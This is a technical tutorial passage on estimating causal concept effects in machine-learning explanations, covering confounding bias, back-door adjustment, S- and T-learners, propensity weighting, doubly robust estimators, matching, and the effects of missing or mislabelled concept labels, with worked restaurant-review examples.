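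### When the bias shrinks the estimate or reverses it

So far the bias has made effects look larger, but it can also work in the other direction. For the model of restaurant recommendations, the conditional difference for service is always

0.1 + 0.5 × (share with good food among good-service reviews − share with good food among bad-service reviews).

Changing the mix of reviews, while leaving the model alone, gives very different results:

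| Both good | Only food good | Only service good | Both bad | Conditional difference for service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.40 |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.10 |
| 225 | 275 | 275 | 225 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | −0.20 |

The effect of good service is 0.1 in every row. The conditional difference is correct only in the second row, where food and service are unrelated. It is half the effect in the third row, zero in the fourth, and negative in the last, which would mean that good service lowers the output.

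The bias pushes the estimate down when the other concept raises the output but is less common alongside the concept under study, or when it lowers the output and is more common alongside that concept. This downward bias shrinks the estimate if it is smaller than the effect and flips the sign if it is larger. A dataset limited to three-star reviews could easily resemble the last rows of the table, because the rating is a collider.

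Unequal effects can contribute to a reversal too. Causal Inference: The Mixtape imagines ten cancer patients and a perfect doctor who gives each of them whichever treatment would let them live longer. The five who have surgery live for 7 more years on average, and the five who have chemotherapy live for 7.4. Surgery therefore looks worse by 0.4 years, although giving it to all ten would add an average of 0.6 years compared with giving all ten chemotherapy. The breakdown is

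−0.4 = 0.6 (average effect) − 4.8 (gap under chemotherapy) + 3.8 (unequal effects).

The surgery patients would have done very badly on chemotherapy, which produces the gap of −4.8. They also gain far more from surgery than the others would. The two biases nearly cancel, so removing only one would make the estimate much worse. The chapter then simulates 10,000 trials, each assigning the ten patients to treatments at random. The average difference across these trials is 0.59, close to the true effect of 0.6.

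### Testing the conditional difference on images

Goyal and colleagues compared the conditional difference with the measured effect of changing a concept in four sets of images. In the first, which contained the coloured bars, they varied how strongly colour correlated with orientation, trained a small three-layer network on each version and measured the effect by flipping the colours.

The last column below, which is not from their experiment, gives the conditional difference for a perfect classifier that ignores colour. It assumes that the two orientations are equally common and that the test images have the stated colour proportions.

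| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | Measured effect of colour | Conditional difference | Perfect colour-blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

A perfect classifier outputs 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one, so its mean output on red bars is the share of red bars that are horizontal. In the last row, this is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.50) = 0.66. For green bars it is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.02, so the difference is 0.64.

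The observed conditional differences are all within 0.05 of these values, even though three of the four networks relied heavily on colour. For an accurate classifier, the conditional difference mostly measures how strongly the concept and the class are associated in the data, which can be calculated from the labels before training a model.

In the second row, a classifier that used only colour would classify 99% of the bars correctly and have a conditional difference of 1.00. One that used only orientation would classify every bar correctly and have a difference of 0.98. Complete reliance on colour and no reliance on it therefore give values only 0.02 apart, so the conditional difference provides little information about the model.

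The strength of the correlation does not determine how much a network relies on it. In another dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red, but with enough training data the network still did not rely on colour. By the same arithmetic, the network's conditional difference would have been about 0.80.

#### Coloured digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Goyal and colleagues gave each digit a typical colour and drew each image's colour at random around it, with spread σ. A smaller σ tied the colours more closely to the digits. They trained a deep network, ResNet-100, to recognise the digits at seven values of σ. The concept was the image's colour, rounded to the nearest of 13 colours. The score was the average absolute difference over the ten classes, which cannot exceed 0.2.

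At the smallest spread, 0.02, changing the colour had a measured effect of 0.094, and the conditional difference was 0.154. At the largest, 0.05, the measured effect was 0.058 and the conditional difference was 0.118. Across all seven settings, the conditional difference was between 1.6 and 2.1 times the measured effect.

Simpler networks trained on the same images tended to rely less on colour than ResNet-100 did. Reliance can therefore vary between models even when the correlation in the data is the same.

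#### Pasted objects and celebrity faces

For the third experiment, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object, always at the same size and position, onto photos of bathrooms and showers. A network had to identify the room, and the concept was whether the object was present. The researchers chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the rooms were easier to tell apart, the networks ignored the object.

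The fourth experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The task was to classify each face as male or female, and the concept was blonde hair. The researchers varied how often blonde hair appeared among the women and men in the training photos. Since they couldn't retake the photos with different hair, they computed the reference effects by changing the hair colour with StarGAN, an image generator. These effects are therefore approximations, and any other change StarGAN made to a face would affect them.

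| Task | Share with the concept in the two classes | Measured or approximate effect | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom / shower | 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.230 |
| Bathroom / shower | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 |
| Bathroom / shower | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.791 |
| Bathroom / shower | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.490 |
| Women / men | 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.152 |
| Women / men | 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.752 |
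| Women / men | 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.706 |
| Women / men | 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.642 |
| Women / men | 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.376 |

The conditional difference was too high in every row, but the relative error varied a lot. The difference was about 20% above the measured effect for the rooms with the strongest correlation, and about three times the reference value for the faces with the weakest correlation.

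The arithmetic for the bars doesn't apply directly to these tasks. It would predict a conditional difference of 0.98 for the 99% / 1% rooms, well above the actual 0.841. The calculation assumes a perfect classifier, so it won't match a network that often confuses bathrooms with showers. For the faces, the stated proportions describe the training photos, and the test photos may have had a different mix.

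#### What the experiments say about rankings

The conditional difference was much better at ranking these networks than at measuring the size of the effects. For the bars, digits and rooms, it ranked the networks in the same order as the measured effects did. For the faces, it swapped only one pair, whose measured effects were close (0.448 and 0.468). The rankings agreed because a stronger correlation in the training data usually raised both the network's reliance on the concept and the conditional difference.

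That result may not hold when someone ranks several concepts for one model, which is a more common task. Suppose the 1,000 reviews were also labeled for generous portions, which were unrelated to food quality or service and added 0.3 to the output. The conditional difference for generous portions would be 0.3, below the 0.4 for service, although their effect would be three times as large as that of service.

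#### How generated counterfactuals compared

Goyal and colleagues tried two versions of their image generator. One generates pairs of new images that differ in the concept, and its estimates for the bars were all within 0.05 of the measured effects. The other redraws a real image with the concept changed.

This second version worked well for the digits and faces but not always for the bars and rooms. For the bars with proportions of 99% and 50%, the measured effect was 0.39. The second version gave 0.04 and the conditional difference gave 0.69, so the second version's error was slightly larger. Its error was also larger for the rooms with the two strongest correlations. Generating counterfactuals can therefore introduce errors larger than the bias it is meant to remove.

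These networks are small by current standards, but the arithmetic for a perfect classifier applies to a model of any size. More recent comparisons do not always include the conditional difference. For example, it is not among the eight methods that Toker and colleagues tested in 2026.

#### Comparing the outputs with the true classes

If the dataset records the correct class of each input, an analyst can repeat the calculation with the correct classes in place of the model's outputs. For the bars with 60% and 40% red, this would give about 0.20, compared with 0.21 for the network's outputs. The close match suggests that the 0.21 mostly reflects the association between colour and class in the images. It doesn't prove that the network ignores colour, because the match is just as close for the 99% / 1% network, where colour has a measured effect of 0.58.

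A large mismatch shows that the model's errors differ between inputs with and without the concept. Suppose diners in the 1,000 reviews recommended 60% of the restaurants with good service and 40% of those with bad service. The difference would be 0.2, half the 0.4 in the model's outputs. The model would be overestimating recommendations after good service and underestimating them after bad service. But this could happen because the model puts too much weight on the food, so the mismatch alone would not show that it puts too much weight on service.

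## Adjusting for other labelled concepts

In the table of 1,000 reviews, the conditional difference for service was 0.4 rather than 0.1, because reviews with good service usually had good food too. An analyst who has food labels can remove this bias by comparing reviews with the same food label. Among reviews with good food, the output is 0.8 for good service and 0.7 for bad service. Among reviews with bad food, it is 0.3 for good service and 0.2 for bad service. The difference is 0.1 in both cases.

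If the two differences were unequal, the analyst would average them, weighting each group by its share of the dataset. Half of the reviews have good food, so the result here is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. In general,

CaCE = Σ P(Z = z) × (E[f(X) | C = 1, Z = z] − E[f(X) | C = 0, Z = z]),

where Z stands for the concepts that the analyst adjusts for and the sum runs over every combination of their values. This is the formula for back-door adjustment.

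The formula replaces an intervention with averages of observed outputs, but it holds only if Z satisfies the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a route through the causal graph that connects the concept to the output and begins with an arrow pointing into the concept. In the restaurant graph, one such path runs from service back to how well the restaurant is run, then forward to the food, the text and the output. As Gat and colleagues state it, the criterion has two parts:

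- The concept under study must not affect anything in Z.
- Z must block every back-door path.

Adjusting for a common cause, or for a link in a chain, blocks the path that runs through it. A collider already blocks the path that runs through it, and adjusting for the collider opens it. In CEBaB, adjusting for the other three concepts is enough only if no unlabelled concept leaves another path open.

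The data must also contain inputs with and without the concept for every combination of values in Z. This condition is called overlap.

### One table, two causal graphs

The estimates of 0.4 and 0.1 come from the same 1,000 rows. The second also uses the food labels and depends on the assumption that service does not affect food, which we cannot confirm from the table.

Suppose good service makes diners enjoy the food more, and this is the only reason good food and good service go together. The table could look the same, with good food in 80% of the reviews with good service and 20% of the others. Improving the service would then raise the output by 0.1 directly and by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 through the food. The causal concept effect would be 0.4, so the conditional difference would be correct. The adjusted estimate of 0.1 would include only the direct effect.

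The estimators below use the other labels in different ways, but none provides a way to choose from the data which labels to use.

### Which concepts to adjust for

An analyst can use a causal graph to choose which concepts to adjust for, as in Gat and colleagues' example of a patient's message that mentions a cough, a loss of taste and a sore throat. One disease causes the cough and the loss of taste, another causes the sore throat, and the cough can also cause the sore throat. When the cough is the concept under study, a back-door path runs through the first disease to the loss of taste, and adjusting for the loss of taste blocks it. The sore throat is a mediator, so the analyst should adjust for it only when estimating the direct effect.

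Which other labelled concepts to adjust for depends on the concept under study. The first row below is from Gat and colleagues, and the other two follow from the same graph.

| Concept under study | Adjust for | Also adjust for, if estimating the direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | Loss of taste | Sore throat |
| Sore throat | Cough | Nothing |
| Loss of taste | Cough | Nothing |

It is therefore risky to adjust every concept for all the others and rank the results. In the earlier clinic example, this would give 0.20 for a cough and 0.30 for a sore throat. But 0.20 is only the cough's direct effect. Its total effect is 0.32, larger than the sore throat's.

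Estimating direct effects also takes more care than the table suggests. The cough and the second disease both cause the sore throat, so the sore throat is a collider as well as a mediator. Among patients with a sore throat, those without a cough are more likely to have the second disease. If that disease also caused a rash that patients mentioned, adjusting for the sore throat would create a link between the cough and the rash, and the analyst would have to adjust for the rash too.

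Adjusting for a pure collider can make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose food and service are unrelated, with 250 reviews for each of the four combinations, so the conditional difference for service is the correct 0.1. Diners give five stars if both are good, three if only one is good, and one if neither is. Only the three-star reviews include both good and bad service, so only they allow a comparison. Among them, reviews with good service and bad food score 0.3, while those with bad service and good food score 0.7. Adjusting for the star rating therefore gives an estimate of −0.4.

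Gat and colleagues do not adjust for the rating, and they leave open whether it affects the text or the text affects it. If a diner first chooses a rating and then writes a review to match, the rating is also a mediator.

Some controls affect only the precision of the estimate. A review's length or style, for example, may change the output without being related to the service. Gat and colleagues point out that controlling for such features wouldn't bias the CaCE and could make the estimate more precise, because it removes chance differences between small groups. But controlling for a label that predicts the concept and doesn't affect the output makes the estimate less precise. If diners who like the service often mention the tip, and f ignores tips, adjusting for tips removes no bias and leaves fewer comparable reviews.

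### Stratification

Stratification applies the back-door formula directly. The analyst sorts the inputs into strata that share the same values of Z, takes the conditional difference within each stratum, and averages:

estimate = Σ (n_z / n) × (mean output with the concept − mean output without it),

where n_z is the number of inputs in stratum z and n is the total. The method makes no assumption about how the concepts combine to produce the output. It needs only a suitable Z and enough inputs of both kinds in every stratum.

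The weights determine which patients the estimated average effect applies to. In the clinic, weighting the effects for patients with and without a fever by each group's share of all patients gives the CaCE of 0.32. Weighting them by each group's share of the patients with a cough gives 0.38, the average effect on patients with a cough.

Stratification fails when there are too many strata. Estimating the effect of service in CEBaB means adjusting for three concepts with three values each, which makes 27 strata. Ten concepts with two values each would make 1,024. Many strata would then contain no reviews, or only reviews with the same value for service. Analysts often drop these strata, but the estimate then describes only the inputs that remain.

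### The S-learner

The S-learner avoids this problem by fitting a single regression to all the data. Abraham and colleagues use a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the labels of all four restaurant concepts. To estimate an effect for one review, they make two predictions, one with the review's actual labels and one with a single label switched, and subtract:

estimate for x = g(c′, z) − g(c, z),

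where g is the fitted regression and z contains the review's other labels. Averaging over the dataset gives an estimate of the CaCE.

The regression can make a prediction for a combination of labels that is absent from the data, because it assumes a simple rule for how the concepts combine. If that rule is wrong, the estimate can be wrong even with the right controls and unlimited data.

For example, good service could raise the output when the food is good but lower it when the food is bad. This could happen if f has learned that diners who praise only the staff are being polite about a disappointing meal.

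| Food | Service | Number of reviews | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 450 | 0.9 |
| Good | Bad | 50 | 0.6 |
| Bad | Good | 150 | 0.1 |
| Bad | Bad | 350 | 0.3 |

The effect of good service is +0.3 with good food and −0.2 with bad food. Each applies to half of the reviews, so the CaCE is 0.05. The conditional difference is 0.36.

Now suppose the analyst fits the linear regression

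g = a + b × (good service) + d × (good food).

This allows only one effect of service, b, for every review. Least squares gives most weight to the group in which good and bad service are more evenly mixed, because that group contains more information about b. The weight is proportional to the number of reviews with good service times the number with bad service, divided by the size of the group. This is 450 × 50 ÷ 500 = 45 for good food and 150 × 350 ÷ 500 = 105 for bad food, so the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The estimate is

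b = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.05.

The estimate has the wrong sign, even though the analyst has adjusted for the only confounder. A logistic regression without an interaction also gives the wrong sign, with an average effect of about −0.045.

The solution is to add an interaction term, a coefficient for reviews where both the food and the service are good. The regression can then match all four outputs exactly. Switching the service label changes the output by +0.3 or −0.2, depending on the food label, for an average of 0.05. But with many concepts, there are too many possible interactions to include them all.

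Gao and Chen use a slightly different formula, which subtracts the explained model's actual output from the regression's prediction with the switched label. Suppose f gives a review 0.9, the regression predicts 0.8 from its labels, and switching the service label changes the prediction to 0.7. Abraham and colleagues' formula gives an effect of −0.1, and Gao and Chen's gives −0.2. The extra −0.1 is the regression's error for that review, which would appear even if service had no effect. These errors largely cancel in averages over the data used to fit the regression, but they matter for individual reviews.

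### The T-learner

The T-learner fits two regressions, one to the inputs with the concept (g₁) and one to the inputs without it (g₀). It then uses both to make a prediction for every input:

estimate = (1/n) Σ (g₁(zᵢ) − g₀(zᵢ)).

Each regression has its own coefficients, so the effect of the concept can vary with every other concept. In the example above, the T-learner gives +0.3 and −0.2 without the analyst having to add an interaction. It also can't drop the concept, whereas a flexible or heavily penalised S-learner may do so if the concept has a small effect.

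The T-learner still assumes that each regression has the right form. A regression with no interaction term for food and noise will miss any interaction between them. The T-learner also splits the data, so its estimates can be poor when one group is small. Adjusting for three concepts with three values each takes seven coefficients, including the intercept. If only ten reviews have the concept, g₁ has only ten rows for estimating them, and its errors carry over into the difference.

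### Propensity weighting

The methods above compare outputs within groups or model how the outputs depend on the concepts. Weighting models how often the concept occurs instead. The propensity score e(z) is the probability that an input has the concept, given its values of Z. Each input gets a weight equal to one divided by the probability of the concept value it actually has:

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Cᵢ f(xᵢ) / e(zᵢ) − (1 − Cᵢ) f(xᵢ) / (1 − e(zᵢ))).

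In the original 1,000 reviews, the probability of good service is 0.8 with good food and 0.2 with bad food. The 400 reviews with good food and good service each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 and count as 500. The 100 with bad food and good service each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and also count as 500. Good and bad food are now equally common among the reviews with good service, and the weighted mean of these reviews is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The same calculation for bad service gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, so the difference is 0.1.

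Weighting requires no assumption about how f combines the concepts, but the propensity scores must be right. The estimate becomes unstable when the scores are close to 0 or 1. If only 1% of the reviews with bad food had good service, each of those reviews would get a weight of 100, and a few unusual texts could determine the result. Analysts sometimes cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the confounding.

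### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with the difference between two predictions and uses the weights to correct the regression's errors:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [g₁(zᵢ) − g₀(zᵢ) + Cᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g₁(zᵢ)) / e(zᵢ) − (1 − Cᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − g₀(zᵢ)) / (1 − e(zᵢ))].

The predictions can come from two regressions or from a single regression with the label switched. The estimate is correct on average in large samples if either the regression or the propensity scores are right.

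The example with the wrong sign shows how this works. The linear regression without an interaction predicts these outputs:

| Food | Service | Output of f | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.9 | 0.865 | +0.035 |
| Good | Bad | 0.6 | 0.915 | −0.315 |
| Bad | Good | 0.1 | 0.205 | −0.105 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.3 | 0.255 | +0.045 |

With the correct propensity scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the correction is 0.035 − (−0.315) = 0.35 for good food and −0.105 − 0.045 = −0.15 for bad food. The average correction is 0.10. Adding it to the regression's estimate of −0.05 gives the true CaCE of 0.05.

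If the regression were right, its errors would be zero and wrong propensity scores would not bias the estimate. The method fails when both the regression and the propensity scores are wrong. Suppose the analyst ignored the food and gave every review a propensity of 0.6, the overall share with good service. The regression's errors would then cancel, since 450 × 0.035 = 150 × 0.105 and 50 × 0.315 = 350 × 0.045. The correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at −0.05.

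Another advantage is that the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. But the method can't correct for a confounder missing from Z, because both models use the same Z.

### Matching on concept labels

In the version of matching that Abraham and colleagues call Approx, the analyst takes an input x and picks at random another input x′ that has the desired value of the concept and the same labels for everything else. The estimated effect is

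f(x′) − f(x).

Gat and colleagues give an example of a valid match with good service for the earlier toy review about the excellent lobster and the rude waiter. The matching review praises the pizza, the service and the cosy atmosphere. Both reviews are positive about the food and ambiance, and neither mentions noise. A review that complains about bland food would not be a valid match.

This procedure assumes that reviews with the same labels are comparable on average. Two such reviews can still differ a lot. One diner may have had lobster and the other pizza, or one may write with more enthusiasm. If outputs for reviews with identical labels have a standard deviation of 0.2, using one match adds an error of about 0.2 to the estimate for a single review. Averaging over ten matches reduces this to about 0.06. But the average converges on the mean output for reviews with those labels, which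 may differ from what this diner's review would have scored.

These differences matter less for the average effect over the whole dataset, where matching on the same labels as stratification gives the same result on average, with some extra noise. Gat and colleagues describe Approx as controlling for all the other labelled concepts. Abraham and colleagues list it as having no control for confounders, which seems inconsistent with how it works.

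Matching fails when no input has the required labels. Gat and colleagues note that a review can have no valid match, in which case Approx returns no estimate. Requiring only some of the labels to agree would produce more matches but reintroduce some of the confounding.

### When two concepts almost always occur together

Every method above relies on inputs that break the correlation between the concept and its confounders. In the original table, these are the 200 reviews whose food and service labels differ. Without them, the analyst could not tell whether f responds to food or to service.

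The next table shows how precision changes as these reviews become rarer. It assumes 1,000 reviews, half with good food and half with good service, and the same effects as before (0.5 for food and 0.1 for service). Among reviews with the same labels, other features of the text make the outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The adjusted estimate uses stratification. The intervals are approximate 95% intervals around each method's average estimate.

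| Reviews where food and service disagree | Conditional difference | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) |
| 200 | 0.40 (0.36 to 0.44) | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| 50 | 0.55 (0.52 to 0.58) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.59 (0.56 to 0.62) | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.22) |
| 2 | 0.60 (0.57 to 0.62) | 0.10 (−0.18 to 0.38) |

As the two concepts become harder to separate, the interval for the adjusted estimate widens. The interval for the conditional difference narrows, even though its estimate moves further from the truth. An analyst who chose the method with the narrower interval would choose the wrong one in the last three rows.

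With ten such reviews, only five have good food and bad service, and the other five have the reverse. The adjusted estimate depends almost entirely on these ten of the dataset's 1,000 rows. It is therefore worth counting the inputs in each combination before fitting anything, and reading the rare ones.

If one combination is missing, stratification and matching make the problem obvious because they have nothing to compare, but regression can hide it. Suppose no review has bad food and good service. A linear S-learner still returns an effect of service for reviews with bad food, by assuming that it is the same as for reviews with good food. A narrow interval around that estimate would not reflect the uncertainty about this assumption. It is safer to estimate the effect only for reviews with good food and to state that restriction.

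### Adjusting for the text itself

The full text of a review contains every concept that f can respond to, including those the four labels miss, but adjusting for it leaves no overlap. The text also determines the concept under study, such as whether the review praises the food, so the propensity score given the full text is 0 or 1.

One of the matching methods that Gat and colleagues tested used a classifier to estimate the probability that each text had the desired concept value, then matched texts with similar probabilities. It did no better than random matching, probably because an accurate classifier mostly detects the concept itself, so its score contains little information about the confounders.

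Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, studied how properties of a text, such as politeness, affect people's responses. They proposed adjusting only for the information a reader picks up other than the property of interest, rather than for the whole text. This requires that the text contain all the confounding, that the reader perceive the property as the writer intended it, and that the other information not completely determine the property.

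The TextCause method fine-tunes DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into a list of numbers that helps predict the outcome. It uses separate coefficients for texts with and without the property, much like a T-learner. The estimate is the average difference between the outcomes predicted with and without the property.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, found that relying on the outcome predictions alone can work badly, and added a doubly robust step. They divide the text into a part that depends only on the concept, a part that depends only on other properties, and a part that depends on both. The first part isn't needed for adjustment, and discarding it can restore overlap. Since nobody can mark these parts in a real text, the method works indirectly:

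1. Train a language model to make two predictions for each text: the outcome if the concept were present (Q₁) and if it were absent (Q₀). Each text gets its predictions from a model trained on other texts.
2. Reduce each text to these two numbers and estimate the propensity score g from them alone.
3. Put the predictions and propensity scores into a doubly robust formula.

The formula in the last step is

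estimate = (1/n) Σ [Cᵢ (yᵢ − Q₀(xᵢ)) / p − (1 − Cᵢ)(yᵢ − Q₀(xᵢ)) g(xᵢ) / (p (1 − g(xᵢ)))],

where yᵢ is the outcome and p is the share of texts with the concept. The first term measures how much higher the outcomes of texts with the concept are than their predicted outcomes without it. The second corrects for errors in those predictions, using texts without the concept and giving most weight to the ones that resemble texts with it. The result is an average direct effect for the texts that have the concept, with the rest of the text unchanged.

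Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The concept was whether a review gave five stars rather than one or two. They simulated the outcome so that they knew the true effect, which was either 0 or 1, and used the type of product as the confounder. Across eight settings, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.56 for the outcome predictions alone and from 0.002 to 0.11 for the doubly robust version. The doubly robust version was more accurate in all but one setting.

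The intervals were less successful. A 95% interval should contain the true effect in about 95% of repetitions, but the doubly robust intervals contained it in 57% to 87%, and the simple intervals for the outcome predictions in at most 2%.

Gui and Veitch also analysed complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to see whether polite complaints were more likely to get a response within 15 days. Without adjustment, politeness appeared to lower the probability by 3.8 percentage points. With the doubly robust method, it appeared to raise it by 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. They consider the second result more plausible, but nobody knows the true effect for these complaints, so the example mainly shows how much the adjustment can change the estimate.

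Using such a method to explain a model raises two further problems. Gui and Veitch assume that the part of the text that depends only on the concept affects the outcome only by showing that the concept is present. But a model may well react more strongly to "superb" than to "good", even though both count as praise for the food. Their proof also requires the outcome to vary when the text is fixed. People may respond differently to the same email, but many models always return the same output for the same text. The statistical guarantees therefore do not apply directly.

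*Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes the natural effect of a property from its isolated effect. Optimistic texts also tend to express positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism includes part of the effect of positive emotion, while the isolated effect does not. *Text-Transport* estimates natural effects because they reflect how the properties appear in real language. An analyst who wants to know whether a model responds to optimism itself needs the isolated effect.

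Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, argue that the main difficulty in estimating an isolated effect is describing the rest of the text. A poor description omits confounders and biases the estimate. They assess how sensitive an estimate is to this bias in terms of fidelity, meaning how well the description captures the rest of the text, and overlap. A more detailed description can improve fidelity by capturing more of the confounding, but it can also reduce overlap by making the concept easier to predict, which leaves fewer texts to compare. Concept labels involve the same tradeoff. Adding value for money as a fifth label might remove some bias from the estimate for service, but it would also divide the reviews into smaller groups.

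## When concept labels are missing or wrong

Adjustment can remove only the confounding that the labels record. Suppose the food labels were missing from the table of 1,000 reviews. An S-learner could then use only the service labels. The resulting error is called omitted-variable bias, and a standard regression result gives its size.

Let C be the concept under study and W the missing one, and suppose that the output is

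f = a + bC + γW.

A regression of W on C splits the missing concept into a part that follows C and a remainder r that is uncorrelated with C:

W = m + δC + r.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

f = (a + γm) + (b + γδ)C + γr.

A regression that omits W therefore estimates b + γδ instead of b. The bias is the effect of the missing concept (γ) times its slope on the included one (δ). *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises this bias as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance".

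In the table, good food adds 0.5 to the output, and the slope of good food on service is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The S-learner therefore estimates 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, the same as the conditional difference.

If the regression includes other labels, δ is the slope that remains after controlling for them. A missing concept therefore causes no bias if the other labels account for its association with C. If the missing concept is a mediator, γδ biases only the estimate of the direct effect.

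### Building substitutes for missing concepts

Gao and Chen propose a method for this problem, the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (MCCE). They assume that a linear formula with every relevant concept would reproduce the model's output exactly. The error of a linear explanation then depends only on how far its coefficients are from the true ones. They show that omitting concepts leaves a residue in the regression that makes it harder to estimate the coefficients without bias.

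MCCE tries to make up for the missing labels with information from the text:

1. Run each text through a language model and take its last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model produces its output. A linear layer reduces this to a few features, H.
2. Regress each feature on the observed concept labels and keep only the residuals. These are the "pseudo-concepts", which are uncorrelated with every observed label.
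3. Regress the output of f on the observed labels and the pseudo-concepts together.
4. To estimate an effect for one review, switch a label, predict the output again and subtract the actual output of f.

Gao and Chen tested this on CEBaB by deleting the labels for one or two of the four restaurant concepts and averaging over all choices of which to delete. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and actual changes in the outputs when a crowdworker edited the review, so lower is better. The causal proxy model is a competing method that trains on human-written counterfactual pairs, which MCCE doesn't need.

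| Explained model | Missing concepts | S-learner | MCCE | Causal proxy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| BERT | 2 | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

MCCE beat the S-learner every time. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from missing concepts, but this doesn't follow from the results. In least squares, adding variables uncorrelated with the observed labels leaves the coefficients on those labels unchanged.

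The 1,000 reviews show the problem. Suppose the food labels are missing but H records food quality perfectly. Subtracting the average food quality for each level of service (0.8 or 0.2) gives a pseudo-concept with these values:

| Food | Service | Pseudo-concept | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Good | Bad | +0.8 | 0.7 |
| Bad | Good | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bad | Bad | −0.2 | 0.2 |

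The regression is then

f = 0.3 + 0.4 × (good service) + 0.5 × (pseudo-concept).

It reproduces all four outputs, but the coefficient for service is still 0.4. The bias comes from the part of food quality that varies with service, and step 2 removes that part.

The error can fall anyway because step 4 subtracts the actual output. When the 500 reviews with bad service are switched to good service, the S-learner without food labels predicts 0.7 for all of them. It therefore estimates an effect of 0.5 for the 400 with bad food and zero for the 100 with good food. The true effect is 0.1, so the average error is 0.34. If the pseudo-concepts keep their values during the switch, MCCE estimates 0.4 for every review, with an error of 0.30. Both methods estimate 0.4 on average, but MCCE's error is smaller because its regression fits each review better.

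Adding the raw features H to the regression would give the correct 0.1 if H recorded only food quality. But the last hidden state of f contains nearly everything that f uses, including the service. The regression could then predict the output from H alone and give service a coefficient of zero. Adjusting for the full text causes the same overlap problem. So MCCE may help predict how f responds to a particular edit, but it does not correct for confounding that the labels miss.

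### Labels that are wrong at random

Now suppose the food labels exist but someone has flipped 10% of them at random. Of the 400 reviews with good food and good service, 40 now have the label "bad food". The other groups change in the same way:

| Service | Recorded food | Actually good | Actually bad | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 360 | 10 | 0.786 |
| Good | Bad | 40 | 90 | 0.454 |
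| Bad | Good | 90 | 40 | 0.546 |
| Bad | Bad | 10 | 360 | 0.214 |

Adjusting for the recorded labels gives 0.786 − 0.546 = 0.24 for good food and 0.454 − 0.214 = 0.24 for bad food, so the estimate is 0.24. The true effect is 0.10 and the raw difference is 0.40, so adjusting for labels that are 90% accurate removes only about half of the bias.

This happens because reviews with the same recorded label still differ in actual food quality. Among reviews whose food is recorded as good, the food really is good in 97% of those with good service (360 of 370) but only 69% of those with bad service (90 of 130). This imbalance makes the estimate 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 higher than the true effect.

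When 20% of the food labels are flipped, the mean output where food is recorded as good is (320 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.3) ÷ 340 = 0.771 with good service and (80 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.2) ÷ 160 = 0.450 with bad service. The difference is 0.32, and it is the same where food is recorded as bad. Adjusting for the recorded labels removes only about a quarter of the bias.

Adjusting for a mismeasured confounder can give an estimate between the true effect and the unadjusted difference. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) cites work by Ogburn and VanderWeele which found that misclassifying a discrete confounder biases the adjusted effect towards the unadjusted one. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) shows that adjusting for a badly measured confounder still reduces bias in many realistic cases when the errors are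 nondifferential, meaning unrelated to the concept under study and to the output.

Errors in the labels for the concept under study can instead shrink the estimate. If the food labels are correct but 10% of the service labels are wrong, each service group contains some reviews that belong in the other, and the adjusted estimate falls from 0.10 to 0.07. In a real dataset with errors in both sets of labels, the estimate could move in either direction.

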